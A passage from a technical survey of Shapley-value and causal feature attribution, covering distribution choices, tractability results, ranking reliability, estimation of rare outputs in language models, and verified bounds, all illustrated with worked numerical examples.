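| 75% | 0.00048 | 0.00099 | 0.00014 | 0.0000006 |
| 100% | 0.00024 | below 10^−28 | 0.0000044 | below 10^−12 |

Grouping greatly improved RegressionMSR at every budget. For LeverageSHAP, the medians got worse with grouping until the budget reached r, although Witter and colleagues write that their estimators consistently outperform the originals. Exploring the graph to form groups also takes extra time, which matters most when each coalition is quick to score.

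### Models that multiply their features

Some models have a formula that makes the coalition sum unnecessary even with hundreds of thousands of features. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, study product games, in which each feature j has a factor u_j and the value of a coalition is the product of its members' factors. They replace the sum over coalitions with an integral:

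φ_i = (u_i − 1) ∫₀¹ Π_{j≠i} (1 − t + t·u_j) dt

To see why this works, suppose each of the other features is included in the coalition independently with probability t. Feature j then contributes a factor of u_j with probability t and 1 otherwise, so its average factor is 1 − t + t·u_j. Because the choices are independent, the average of the product is the product of these averages. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 makes all coalition sizes equally likely, as the Shapley formula requires.

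With two factors, u1 = 2 and u2 = 3, the coalition values are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The integral of 1 + 2t from 0 to 1 is also 2.

The integrand is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard rule, integrates it exactly from its values at n/2 points (rounded up). For 20 features, ten points replace 524,288 coalitions per feature. Mohammadi and colleagues also derive an error bound for using fewer points when the analyst can accept a small error.

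One test of the method used a Cox model, a standard model of survival times, with 396,065 features from brain tumour patients. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a GPU. Allowing an error of 10^−6 reduced this to between 41 and 53 points and 0.36 seconds per patient. These times exclude finding the points and their weights. Each explanation averaged over only 30 background patients, so sampling error remains.

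The method also covers sums of products, including decision trees and some kernel methods. It works for logistic regression too, if the analyst explains the odds p/(1 − p) instead of the probability p, for which exact Shapley values are #P-hard. This choice affects the explanation because a few confident predictions can dominate the average odds. For example, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the odds from 1 to 99. Ordinary neural networks are not short sums of products, so an analyst would need a surrogate for them, such as a tensor network.

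### Sparse explanations of text

A prompt with 1,000 words has 2^1000, or about 10^301, coalitions. Recent methods for language models score a coalition by masking every word outside it and running the model once. They then look for a short formula that predicts these scores.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to illustrate why single-word scores are not enough. Removing "never" reverses the meaning, so methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" a positive score and don't show that the effect comes from the pair.

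SPEX uses a Fourier transform to write the scores as a sum of interactions. Each interaction T is a set of words with a coefficient F(T). The sum adds F(T) if the coalition contains an even number of the words in T and subtracts it if the number is odd. For example, if a review scores 1 with both "never" and "fails" or with neither, and −1 with only one of them, a single interaction of size two describes all four scores.

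Once the coefficients are known, Shapley values can be computed directly from them. An interaction among an odd number of words |T| adds −2F(T)/|T| to the Shapley value of each of its words, while an interaction among an even number adds nothing. Both words in the simplified example therefore have a Shapley value of zero, although removing either one reverses the score. Shapley values can hide an interaction even though they average over every coalition.

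SPEX assumes that most of the coefficients are close to zero. It chooses masks that sort the interactions into groups, so that many groups contain only one large coefficient. Changing the masks in a planned way either flips that coefficient's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in the interaction. An error-correcting code then recovers the words from the pattern of signs. With Kang and colleagues' settings, an input of 1,000 words takes about 38,000 model runs. They report that SPEX reconstructed language models' outputs up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that score words separately.

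Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the tens of thousands of runs used to explain one prompt by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups formed by leaving out one word usually do too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks, fits trees to the results and extracts the interactions from them.

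The tests of ProxySPEX used film reviews and reading passages of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees on the reviews and images. On average, ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model with one coefficient per feature. The largest language model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether the interactions of much larger models are equally sparse.

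Neither method estimates the average over real inputs that an ACE or a do-Shapley value requires, because both use a masked sentence in place of all the sentences that could have filled the gaps. ProxySPEX has a separate problem with Shapley values because it includes each feature in a mask with probability 1/2. With 100 features, 99.8% of the coalitions it tests contain between 35 and 65 of them. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to every coalition size, so 69% of the weight falls on coalitions outside that range. Butler and colleagues test how well the fitted formula predicts the model's output on randomly masked inputs, but a formula can do well on that test and still give wrong Shapley values.

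## Which distribution the other features should be averaged over

An analyst who sets x1 to 1 has to take the values of the other features from some distribution. Researchers have proposed four distributions, which can give different effects for the same model and data. A larger sample does not remove these differences, because each distribution defines a different average.

### Four distributions and what they require

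The simplest choice is to treat the features as independent and draw each one from its own marginal distribution. For n features with k values each, this requires only n(k − 1) probabilities, but it ignores all correlations between features.

With joint background data, an analyst can draw whole rows and overwrite the features she sets, so she does not have to model the correlations. Papers call the resulting Shapley values "interventional" or "marginal". These values keep the dependence among the features being averaged over, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out, although papers sometimes describe them loosely as assuming independent features.

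The conditional distribution is the distribution of the other features among inputs that share the fixed values. When one binary feature is fixed, the analyst can keep only the matching rows. Shapley values require fixing many features at once, so too few rows may match. If all combinations are equally common, fixing ten binary features leaves about ten matching rows out of 10,000, and fixing 14 leaves fewer than one on average. The analyst then has to fit a model that predicts the missing features from the fixed ones, for up to 2^n sets of fixed features, where n is the total number of features.

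The last option is the distribution the other features would have if someone intervened in the real world to set the feature's value. It requires a causal graph of the features and, for each feature the intervention affects, a rule that gives its value or probabilities from its direct causes.

In the original example, f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), where x2 and x3 agree in 80% of cases and x1 is unrelated to both. With x1 set to 1, the average output is 0.75 if the analyst assumes the features are independent and 0.60 under each of the other three distributions.

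Now suppose that x1 causes x2, so that x2 is 1 with probability 0.8 when x1 is 1 and with probability 0.2 when x1 is 0. Each of x1, x2 and x3 is 1 half the time overall, and x3 is independent of the other two. If x1 is set to 1 in the world, x2 and x3 are both 0 with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the average output is 0.90. Overwriting x1 with 1 in background rows leaves x2 at its overall rate of 0.5, so the average output is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

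Finally, if x2 causes x1 instead and all the frequencies stay the same, setting x1 no longer changes x2, so the intervention gives 0.75. But 80% of the rows with x1 = 1 have x2 = 1, so the conditional average is still 0.90.

| Distribution of the other features | What the analyst needs | x1 unrelated to x2 and x3 | x1 causes x2 | x2 causes x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each feature's frequencies | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
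| Joint background data | A sample of whole rows | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conditional on the fixed features | A model of the rest for every coalition | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After intervention in the world | A causal graph and a rule for each affected feature | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The worlds in the last two columns produce identical data, so no number of records of these three features would let the analyst determine whether the effect in the world is 0.90 or 0.75.

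### The case for background data

SHAP's developers, Lundberg and Lee, originally defined a coalition's score with the conditional distribution. Because the conditional average was hard to compute, they substituted the average over background data, which they justified by assuming that the features are independent. Other researchers then looked for better approximations to the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues argue that this made things worse, because the average over background data was the right quantity to compute, not an approximation to it.

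Their simplest example is a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2, where the two features are always equal and each is 1 half the time. Take the input (1, 1). Under the conditional distribution, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. So x2 contributes 0.5 if it joins the coalition first and nothing if it joins second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. With background data, its Shapley value is 0, as expected for a feature the model never uses.

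The general argument depends on the distinction between a person's true features and the algorithm's inputs. Setting one input does not change the others, whatever the causal relations among the true features. This would not hold for a network with connections among its inputs, such as the one Reddy and colleagues train.

Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should score zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate about indirect influence, in which some researchers want to credit any feature that helps predict the features a model does use. For example, a lender could drop gender from its model but keep other features that reveal it.

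In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen and colleagues show a benefit and a drawback of using the conditional distribution. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index, which was not an input, got no credit with background data but did get credit under the conditional distribution, because it correlates with the inputs. Including it among the features to explain also lowered the other features' scores, although the model had not changed. A conditional explanation can therefore reveal a proxy, but its scores depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

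### The case for the world's graph

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations should include the effects a feature has through other features. They use a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, although season affects temperature. For two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter, explanations based on background data are the same, even though 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

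Suppose the average temperature is 11°C over the year, 5°C in winter and 14°C in autumn, and each degree adds 10 rentals to the prediction. On both days the prediction is 20 rentals above average.

| Shapley values | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background data | 0 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Causal, all orders | −30 | +50 | +15 | +5 |
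| Causal, causes before effects | −60 | +80 | +30 | −10 |

The middle row averages over both orders of setting the two features. If season is set first, it changes the expected temperature and gets credit for that. If temperature is set first, season can no longer change it. The bottom row uses only the order in which season comes first, so season gets the whole indirect effect. Heskes and colleagues say that the choice between these two rows may depend on the context, but they warn that the bottom one is fragile. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. At an input where the model outputs 1, both features normally have a Shapley value of 1/4, but adding an arrow of zero strength between them changes the values to 0 and 1/2.

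Here the conditional distribution would give the same figures as the middle row. It would also give those figures if the arrow ran the other way, or if a hidden common cause linked the two features. Heskes and colleagues regard this as an error, because in those two cases setting the first feature would leave the second unchanged.

Their framework also relates the results from background data to those from the world's causal graph. In the world where x1 causes x2, the average output before anyone intervenes is 0.45. Setting x1 to 1 while leaving x2 at its overall rate raises the average to 0.75, a direct effect of 0.30. Letting x2 respond raises it further to 0.90, an indirect effect of 0.15. An analyst who knows the graph can report both effects, leaving only disagreement about which to call the explanation.

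The graph is hard to get. Heskes and colleagues offer a version for analysts with partial knowledge, which uses a causal chain graph to put groups of features in causal order without requiring an order inside each group. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead uses causal discovery, which infers a graph from the data, and weights each feature by its share of the total causal effect on the target. Discovery is risky when different graphs fit the data equally well, as in the last two columns of the first table, where choosing the wrong arrow changes the effect by 0.15.

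### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues hold that the right distribution depends on the purpose. They recommend background data for explaining a particular model and the conditional distribution for learning about the process that produced the data, and they support each recommendation with an experiment.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from background data.

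This result follows almost directly from the definitions. For a linear model, the Shapley value from background data is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which is how much the output changes when the feature moves to its mean. The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so no other ranking could have done better on this test.

The application is also less clear than the experiment suggests, because a rejected applicant cannot change one field of her record and keep the rest fixed. If she pays off a debt, her credit score and monthly payments change as well, so the advice she needs depends on the real-world causal graph of these features.

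The other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. Averaging over background data then gives the dropped genes no credit, while averaging over the conditional distribution shares credit among the group. Ranking the genes by their credit under the conditional distribution recovered more of the 40 genes.

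That makes it useful for choosing which genes to test in a laboratory, which was Chen and colleagues' purpose. It does not measure the effect of altering a gene. When x2 causes x1, the conditional average is 0.90, but setting x1 to 1 gives 0.75. Chen and colleagues also found that an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, divides the credit among them without further adjustment. An analyst who can choose the model can therefore get a similar benefit without computing conditional averages.

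Averaging over the conditional distribution takes far more computation than averaging over background data. For a linear model with background data, each Shapley value takes one subtraction and one multiplication. With the conditional distribution, even if the features are jointly normal, Chen and colleagues' exact method takes about n³ · 2^n operations for n features, or 8 billion for 20 features. The slowest part depends only on the means and covariances, so it can be done once and reused for every input. Chen and colleagues also found that sampling estimates converge more slowly as correlations get stronger.

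### Inputs that never occur

Overwriting a feature can create an input unlike any real one. If an analyst sets age to 25 in the record of a 60-year-old with 35 years of work experience, the model has to score a 25-year-old with 35 years of experience, and nothing in its training ensures that the score will be sensible.

The same problem affects permutation importance, a popular measure of how much worse a model's predictions become when one column of the data is shuffled. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) derives this measure for linear regression. On average it equals 2β² times the sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean, where β is the fitted coefficient. The other features do not appear in this formula, so unrealistic combinations do not particularly distort the result. A linear model continues along the same straight line outside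 the data, but trees and neural networks follow no such fixed rule, so their predictions for unrealistic combinations can depend on accidents of training.

The earlier comparison of x1 with x1 AND x2 shows how large the effect can be. If the two features are always equal, the two models agree on every real input, but with x1 set to 1 their interventional expectations are 1 and 0.5. Both figures correctly describe the models but are poor evidence about either model's outputs for real people, and retraining on the same data could replace one model with the other without affecting accuracy.

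Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue that avoiding this extrapolation requires at least one more model, such as one retrained without the feature. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three alternatives in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The first shuffles a feature in a way that takes account of the others. The second uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features with the same correlations. The third uses a restricted form of accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which move a feature by small steps near its actual value and add up the changes in the output. Borgonovo and colleagues report that these methods reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

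All of these remedies require the analyst either to model how the features are related or to ask about smaller changes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* presents the same choice as a dilemma, in which the conditional distribution requires extra modelling and the interventional distribution produces unrealistic inputs. An auditor may still want the unrealistic inputs, because the model's response to a false application matters if someone could submit one to the lender.

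### When the average has no value

An unrealistic input can make a Shapley value undefined. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women, and rejects everyone it does not check. Half of the applicants have good credit. The features are gender, credit and whether the applicant failed a check, and the function to explain is the probability of approval given all three. Only people with bad credit can fail a check, so the function is undefined for an applicant with good credit and a failed check.

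When the coalition is empty, drawing the features independently gives this combination a probability of 0.5 × 0.275, or about 0.14. Every Shapley value uses the empty coalition's score, so no applicant has a defined Shapley value.

Heskes and colleagues' causal version works for some applicants. It simulates the check from the applicant's credit, so it produces the impossible combination of good credit and a failed check only if the analyst sets the check's result directly. Alice, a woman with bad credit who did not fail a check, gets a finite value for each feature. Bob, a man with bad credit who did fail one, gets no finite values, because setting his check to "failed" leaves credit at its usual distribution, which puts half of the weight on good credit. Overwriting background rows fails for Bob in the same way. The conditional distribution avoids this problem because everyone who failed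 a check has bad credit.

In this example, the function comes from the bank's own causal model. A trained neural network would return a number even for an impossible applicant with good credit and a failed check. The analyst would then get a Shapley value with no warning that it partly depends on that output.

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a different measure, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), of which features were responsible for a particular outcome. The analyst draws a set of features to change and a set of other variables, called witnesses, to hold at their actual values. She then runs the causal model twice with the same noise, once with the chosen features at their actual values and once with them changed. A feature scores highly if, on average over many draws, the outcome recurs in the first run and reverses in the second.

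In Alice's case, including a witness changes whether gender or credit scores higher. If the analyst changes only her gender, the bank will probably check her credit and reject her anyway. If the analyst also holds "did not fail a check" fixed, changing her gender gets Alice the loan. With this witness, PCI gives gender 0.263 and credit 0.199. Without it, PCI gives gender 0.210 and credit 0.240. SHAP applied to gender and credit alone also scores credit higher, with 0.107 for gender and 0.174 for credit.

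Urbaniak and colleagues consider gender the right answer because the bank usually didn't look at Alice's credit. Their view is reasonable, but the ranking depends on the analyst's choice of witness. PCI also needs a complete causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, which is more than any of the four distributions requires. In one benchmark, listing every combination of causes and witnesses timed out at about 17 variables, while sampling handled between 73 and 145 variables within an hour. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that sampling does not improve the asymptotic complexity.

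### Which Shapley values are tractable

The choice of distribution also affects whether a fast exact algorithm can exist. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three variants of SHAP. Conditional SHAP uses the distribution of the other features given the fixed ones, and interventional SHAP uses the joint distribution with the fixed features overwritten. Baseline SHAP takes the other features' values from a single reference input, so each set of fixed features needs only one model evaluation.

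They consider independent features, datasets and hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates features in sequence from an unobserved state that changes at each step. Hidden Markov models include the other two as special cases, as well as ordinary Markov chains. In the table, "polynomial" means that an exact polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false.

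| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Sum of trees (regression) | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Weighted automaton | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
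| Vote among trees (classification) | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard for hidden Markov models |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard for hidden Markov models |

Conditional and interventional SHAP are the same when the features are independent. For the first four models, dependence between features makes conditional SHAP hard to compute but leaves interventional SHAP easy. This result extends TreeSHAP, which works with a dataset, and LinearSHAP, which assumes independent features, to the wider family of hidden Markov models.

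The algorithm relies on weighted automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and multiply by a matrix for each symbol. Hidden Markov models have the same form, and the first three models in the table convert to this form efficiently. Marzouk and colleagues also build small automata for the Shapley weights and for the rule that takes a feature's value from the explained input if the feature is in the coalition and from the background input otherwise. Combining all these automata turns the sums over backgrounds and coalitions into matrix products, as in the tensor-train method.

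The same method computes global Shapley values in polynomial time. A feature's global Shapley value is the average of its Shapley values over all inputs. Positive and negative values can cancel in this average, so the global value can be near zero even when the model uses the feature.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for tree ensembles that vote. The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into such an ensemble. Each clause gets a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and a shared extra feature equals 1, and another m − 1 trees always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every clause is true and the extra feature is 1. The explained input is all 1s and the reference input is all 0s, so each coalition of the other features corresponds to one assignment of the formula's variables. The extra feature therefore has a positive Shapley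 value exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. If the ensemble summed the trees' outputs instead of taking a vote, a feature's Shapley value for the ensemble would be the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees.

For sigmoid networks, the proof uses a vote among shareholders with different numbers of votes, which a small network can simulate. Deciding whether a given shareholder's votes can never change the result is co-NP-complete, about as hard as satisfiability.

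Both proofs use baseline SHAP, which involves no averaging within a coalition. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of coalitions, so changing the distribution cannot remove it. Computing only an ACE avoids this difficulty, because an ACE involves no sum over coalitions.

### Whether the cheaper choice is defensible

Assuming that the features are independent rarely saves effort, because an analyst who has the rows to estimate each feature's frequency can draw whole rows just as easily. The assumption makes sense if the features are independent, or if she can see only the separate frequencies because of privacy rules.

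Averaging the other features over background data takes little computation and is justified when the question is how a model responds to its inputs. It needs no causal graph, and for trees and linear models it allows exact Shapley values in cases where the conditional distribution does not. An analyst who only wants to know what a model does with a feature has no reason to do the extra computation that conditional SHAP requires, though that difficulty is not a reason to avoid conditional SHAP when looking for proxies.

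For effects in the world, averages that are easy to compute are correct only in some cases. If a feature affects none of the other inputs, setting it in the world leaves their distribution unchanged, so background data give the correct average. This is why both figures are 0.75 when x2 causes x1. If the feature shares no causes with the other inputs and none of them causes it, the analyst can average over the rows that already have the chosen value. A randomly assigned treatment meets this condition. A single ACE may therefore require knowing only a few arrows of the graph, but Shapley values require the same knowledge for every coalition.

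Outside these cases, background data is easy to use, but using it can favour the party being audited. A lender that removes gender from its model's inputs can truthfully report that gender has an ACE of zero on the model's output, even if income and job history carry most of the same information. A regulator who wants to know whether women receive worse scores because of their gender would have to specify which paths from gender to the score count as unfair, then estimate the effects along those paths.

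## How accurate an estimate has to be

An engineer debugging a model may only want a rough ranking of its features, and a small sample is often enough for that. Finding the sign of a small effect takes a larger sample, and measuring an effect on a rare output can take hundreds of millions of model runs. An auditor may need a guarantee that sampling can't provide, however many runs are used.

### Ranking features

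Suppose two features have Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.10, and an analyst estimates them by permutation sampling. Each feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 across sampled orders. If the estimates are independent, their difference after N orders has a standard error of 0.42/√N. With 18 orders, the gap of 0.20 is about twice the standard error, so the analyst ranks the features correctly about 97.5% of the time. If the gap were 0.002, the same reliability would take about 173,000 orders.

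The gap between the K-th feature's value and the next one's therefore limits how reliable a list of the top K features can be. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) states the required number of sampled orders in terms of this gap, and treats the error from an approximate model separately. A surrogate that is within ε of the network on every coalition can be wrong by up to 2ε on each Shapley value, so two features are certain to be ranked correctly only if their values differ by more than 4ε, however many orders the analyst samples.

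Recent studies have found large errors in practice. Mohammadi and colleagues used their near-exact method to check two sampling methods on 80 texts. In a typical text, KernelSHAP's worst error was 10% to 43% of the largest attribution, depending on the collection of texts. For the simpler SamplingSHAP, it was 16% to 84%. Errors this large can easily put features in the wrong order.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) compares feature rankings from the SHAP software with those from another tool, nuSHAP, on 11 datasets. It measures agreement by rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 when the top features differ. The average was 0.84 for irises, 0.37 for census data and 0.0 for MNIST digits. The two tools may define their scores differently, so sampling error may account for only part of the disagreement.

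Small errors in the values can change the ranking of features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that the distance between two explanations' values was often close to zero even when their rankings differed substantially, because features with nearly equal values swapped places. A study that reports only the average error in the values can miss these changes in ranking.

The most influential features are usually easier to identify than those in the middle of the ranking. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that rated the review "plot is fun but confusing" negative. With random replacements for the missing words, "confusing" and "fun" ranked as the most influential words at every sample size, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" were misleading in most cases.

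*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives a test for how much of a ranking is reliable. The feature with the highest estimate may rank first partly by luck, so an ordinary significance test would overstate its significance. The paper's test corrects for this by considering only samples in which that feature would have come first. The analyst tests the ranks in order, starting from the top, and stops at the first failure. A second method keeps sampling until the top K features pass, using a sequential test that remains valid when the analyst checks the results repeatedly. This can take a very long time if two features are almost tied.

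An improvement that takes less computation is to pair each sampled order with its reverse. Feature i comes before feature j in one order and after it in the other, so the pair splits any interaction between them equally. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that paired sampling gives exact values if no interaction involves more than two features.

For debugging, mistakes in ranking nearly tied features may not matter. If a hospital's model relies heavily on a patient's record number, an engineer can discover this from a small sample, and the order of the ninth and tenth features will not affect what she does next. Near-ties matter more when someone acts only on the top of the list. Goldwasser and Hooker give the example of a scientist who chooses genes for further study by their importance scores. If she can study only five, swapping the fifth and sixth changes which genes she studies.

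### The sign of a small effect

Suppose a feature's ACE is 0.001 and an analyst wants to know whether it is positive. In the earlier example of shared rows, the difference between the two outputs for a row had a variance of 0.009. With that variance, she needs about 71,000 rows to have an 80% chance that her 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If she drew a separate sample for each value of the feature, she would need about 1.4 million rows per value. Both are practical for a small model but require a lot of compute for a large one.

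No sample can show that an effect is exactly zero, because the interval around the estimate always includes small nonzero effects. A biased method can give a small effect the wrong sign. If the Taylor estimate of an ACE is 0.01 too low, a true effect of 0.001 is estimated as −0.009.

### Rare outputs

Suppose a model produces a harmful output for one input in a million. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 rows for an error of 0.01, and a sample of that size has a 98% chance of containing no harmful outputs, which would make the estimate 0. That estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, but it doesn't distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

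If an output has a small probability p, an estimate of p from N sampled inputs has a standard error of about √(p/N), or 1/√(Np) as a fraction of p. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 occurrences of the output (Np = 100). When p is one in a million, that means 10^8 samples. At one second and one cent per model call, they would take about three years and cost $1 million.

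Estimating a feature's effect on the output takes even more samples. If changing the feature raises the output's probability from one in a million to two in a million, getting the standard error down to 10% of the effect takes 300 million samples for each of the feature's two values, assuming each value is sampled separately.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing inputs from a distribution Q under which the rare output is more common. To correct for this, the analyst weights each occurrence by P(z)/Q(z), where z is the sampled input and P is the original distribution. The weighted average has the right expected value as long as Q gives some probability to every input that produces the output.

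For example, suppose 20 independent binary features each equal 1 half the time, and the output occurs only when all 20 are 1, which has a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. If the analyst instead draws each feature as 1 with probability 0.95, the output occurs in 36% of samples, and each occurrence gets a weight of (0.5/0.95)^20, or about 2.7 × 10^−6. Estimating the original probability with a relative standard error of 10% then takes 179 samples instead of about 100 million.

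The method can fail without warning if Q misses some of the inputs that produce the output. Suppose the output also occurs when all 20 features are 0. The output's true probability doubles, but samples from Q will almost certainly never include that case, so the estimate will be half the true value and its confidence interval will be as narrow as before. This is consistent with the proof that approximation within a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard, since finding a good Q can be as hard as finding the inputs that produce the output.

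#### Tests on language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew input tokens independently from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and estimated how often the model's top prediction would be a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs, but gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

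One of the importance sampling methods uses the model's gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score, and draws those tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

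They compared these with a method that does not need to find an input that produces the target. It splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did better than this method.

In this comparison, many of the methods' estimates were exactly 0, where the error measure is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which an analyst would not have in practice. This adjustment favoured importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests with an error measure that allows zeros. They found that importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest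 tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them and makes small random changes to the copies. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well the assumed distribution matches the model's actual activations.

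When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting usually beat recombination. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A safety auditor might prefer recombination for that reason, but it can still underestimate, so its estimates are not upper bounds.

These experiments concern single tokens in small models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) studies larger models and safety-related behaviour. Its method samples only from the original model, but periodically moves computation towards partly written responses that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling. The method also avoids learning a separate distribution Q, which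 is difficult because ordinary sampling produces only about one example of the event in every 1/p runs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out.

### Comparing error guarantees

Sampling also provides an estimate of its own error. For a Shapley value averaged over T runs, *SHAP@k* (2023) gives a 95% confidence interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. This interval is valid only if the average is approximately normally distributed, which fails for rare outputs. If an output never occurs in the sample, σ is 0 and the interval has no width. A better calculation puts the 95% upper limit on the output's probability at about 3/N, where N is the number of samples. An auditor who wants to show that a probability is below one in a million therefore needs about three million samples in which the output never occurs.

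The Taylor method provides no such interval. An analyst can bound its error only if they can bound the third derivatives of f and know how far inputs lie from their mean. If no third derivative in any direction exceeds M in size, the error is at most M/6 times the average cubed distance from the mean. With 100 binary features, each equal to 1 half the time, every input is at distance 5 from the mean and the bound is about 21M. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require M to be below 0.0005. The bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks, which have no derivatives at their bends.

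For a given set of background rows, an exact algorithm has only rounding error, and for some models it is also faster than sampling. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) reports about two seconds per explanation for kernel models with 50 features, compared with about 30 seconds for methods that sampled 500 coalitions. But an exact algorithm doesn't remove the sampling error from the background rows. With 100 rows and outputs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of a single average at 0.14 with 95% confidence.

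### Verified bounds on Shapley values

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to contain a neural network's Shapley values for a given set of background rows. They use techniques from neural network verification, which aims to prove that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in some range. The basic step, bound propagation, takes a range for each input feature and calculates the range of possible values at each layer.

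An example is the small network f = ReLU(x1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − x3)), with (1, 1, 1) as the input to explain and (0, 0, 0) as the only background row. The output is always 0 when x1 is 0, so the contribution of x1 to a coalition equals the output with x1 set to 1.

1. If x2 and x3 can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does the output. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore between 0 and 1.
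2. Now split the coalitions into those with x2 and those without it. With x2 = 1, the inner ReLU is always 0 and the output is exactly 1. These coalitions have half the total weight, so they contribute exactly 0.5. The other half still contributes between 0 and 0.5, which narrows the Shapley value to between 0.5 and 1.
3. Split the coalitions without x2 according to whether they contain x3. Those with x3 give an output of 1 and have a weight of 1/6, while those without it give 0. The Shapley value is exactly 0.5 + 1/6 = 2/3.

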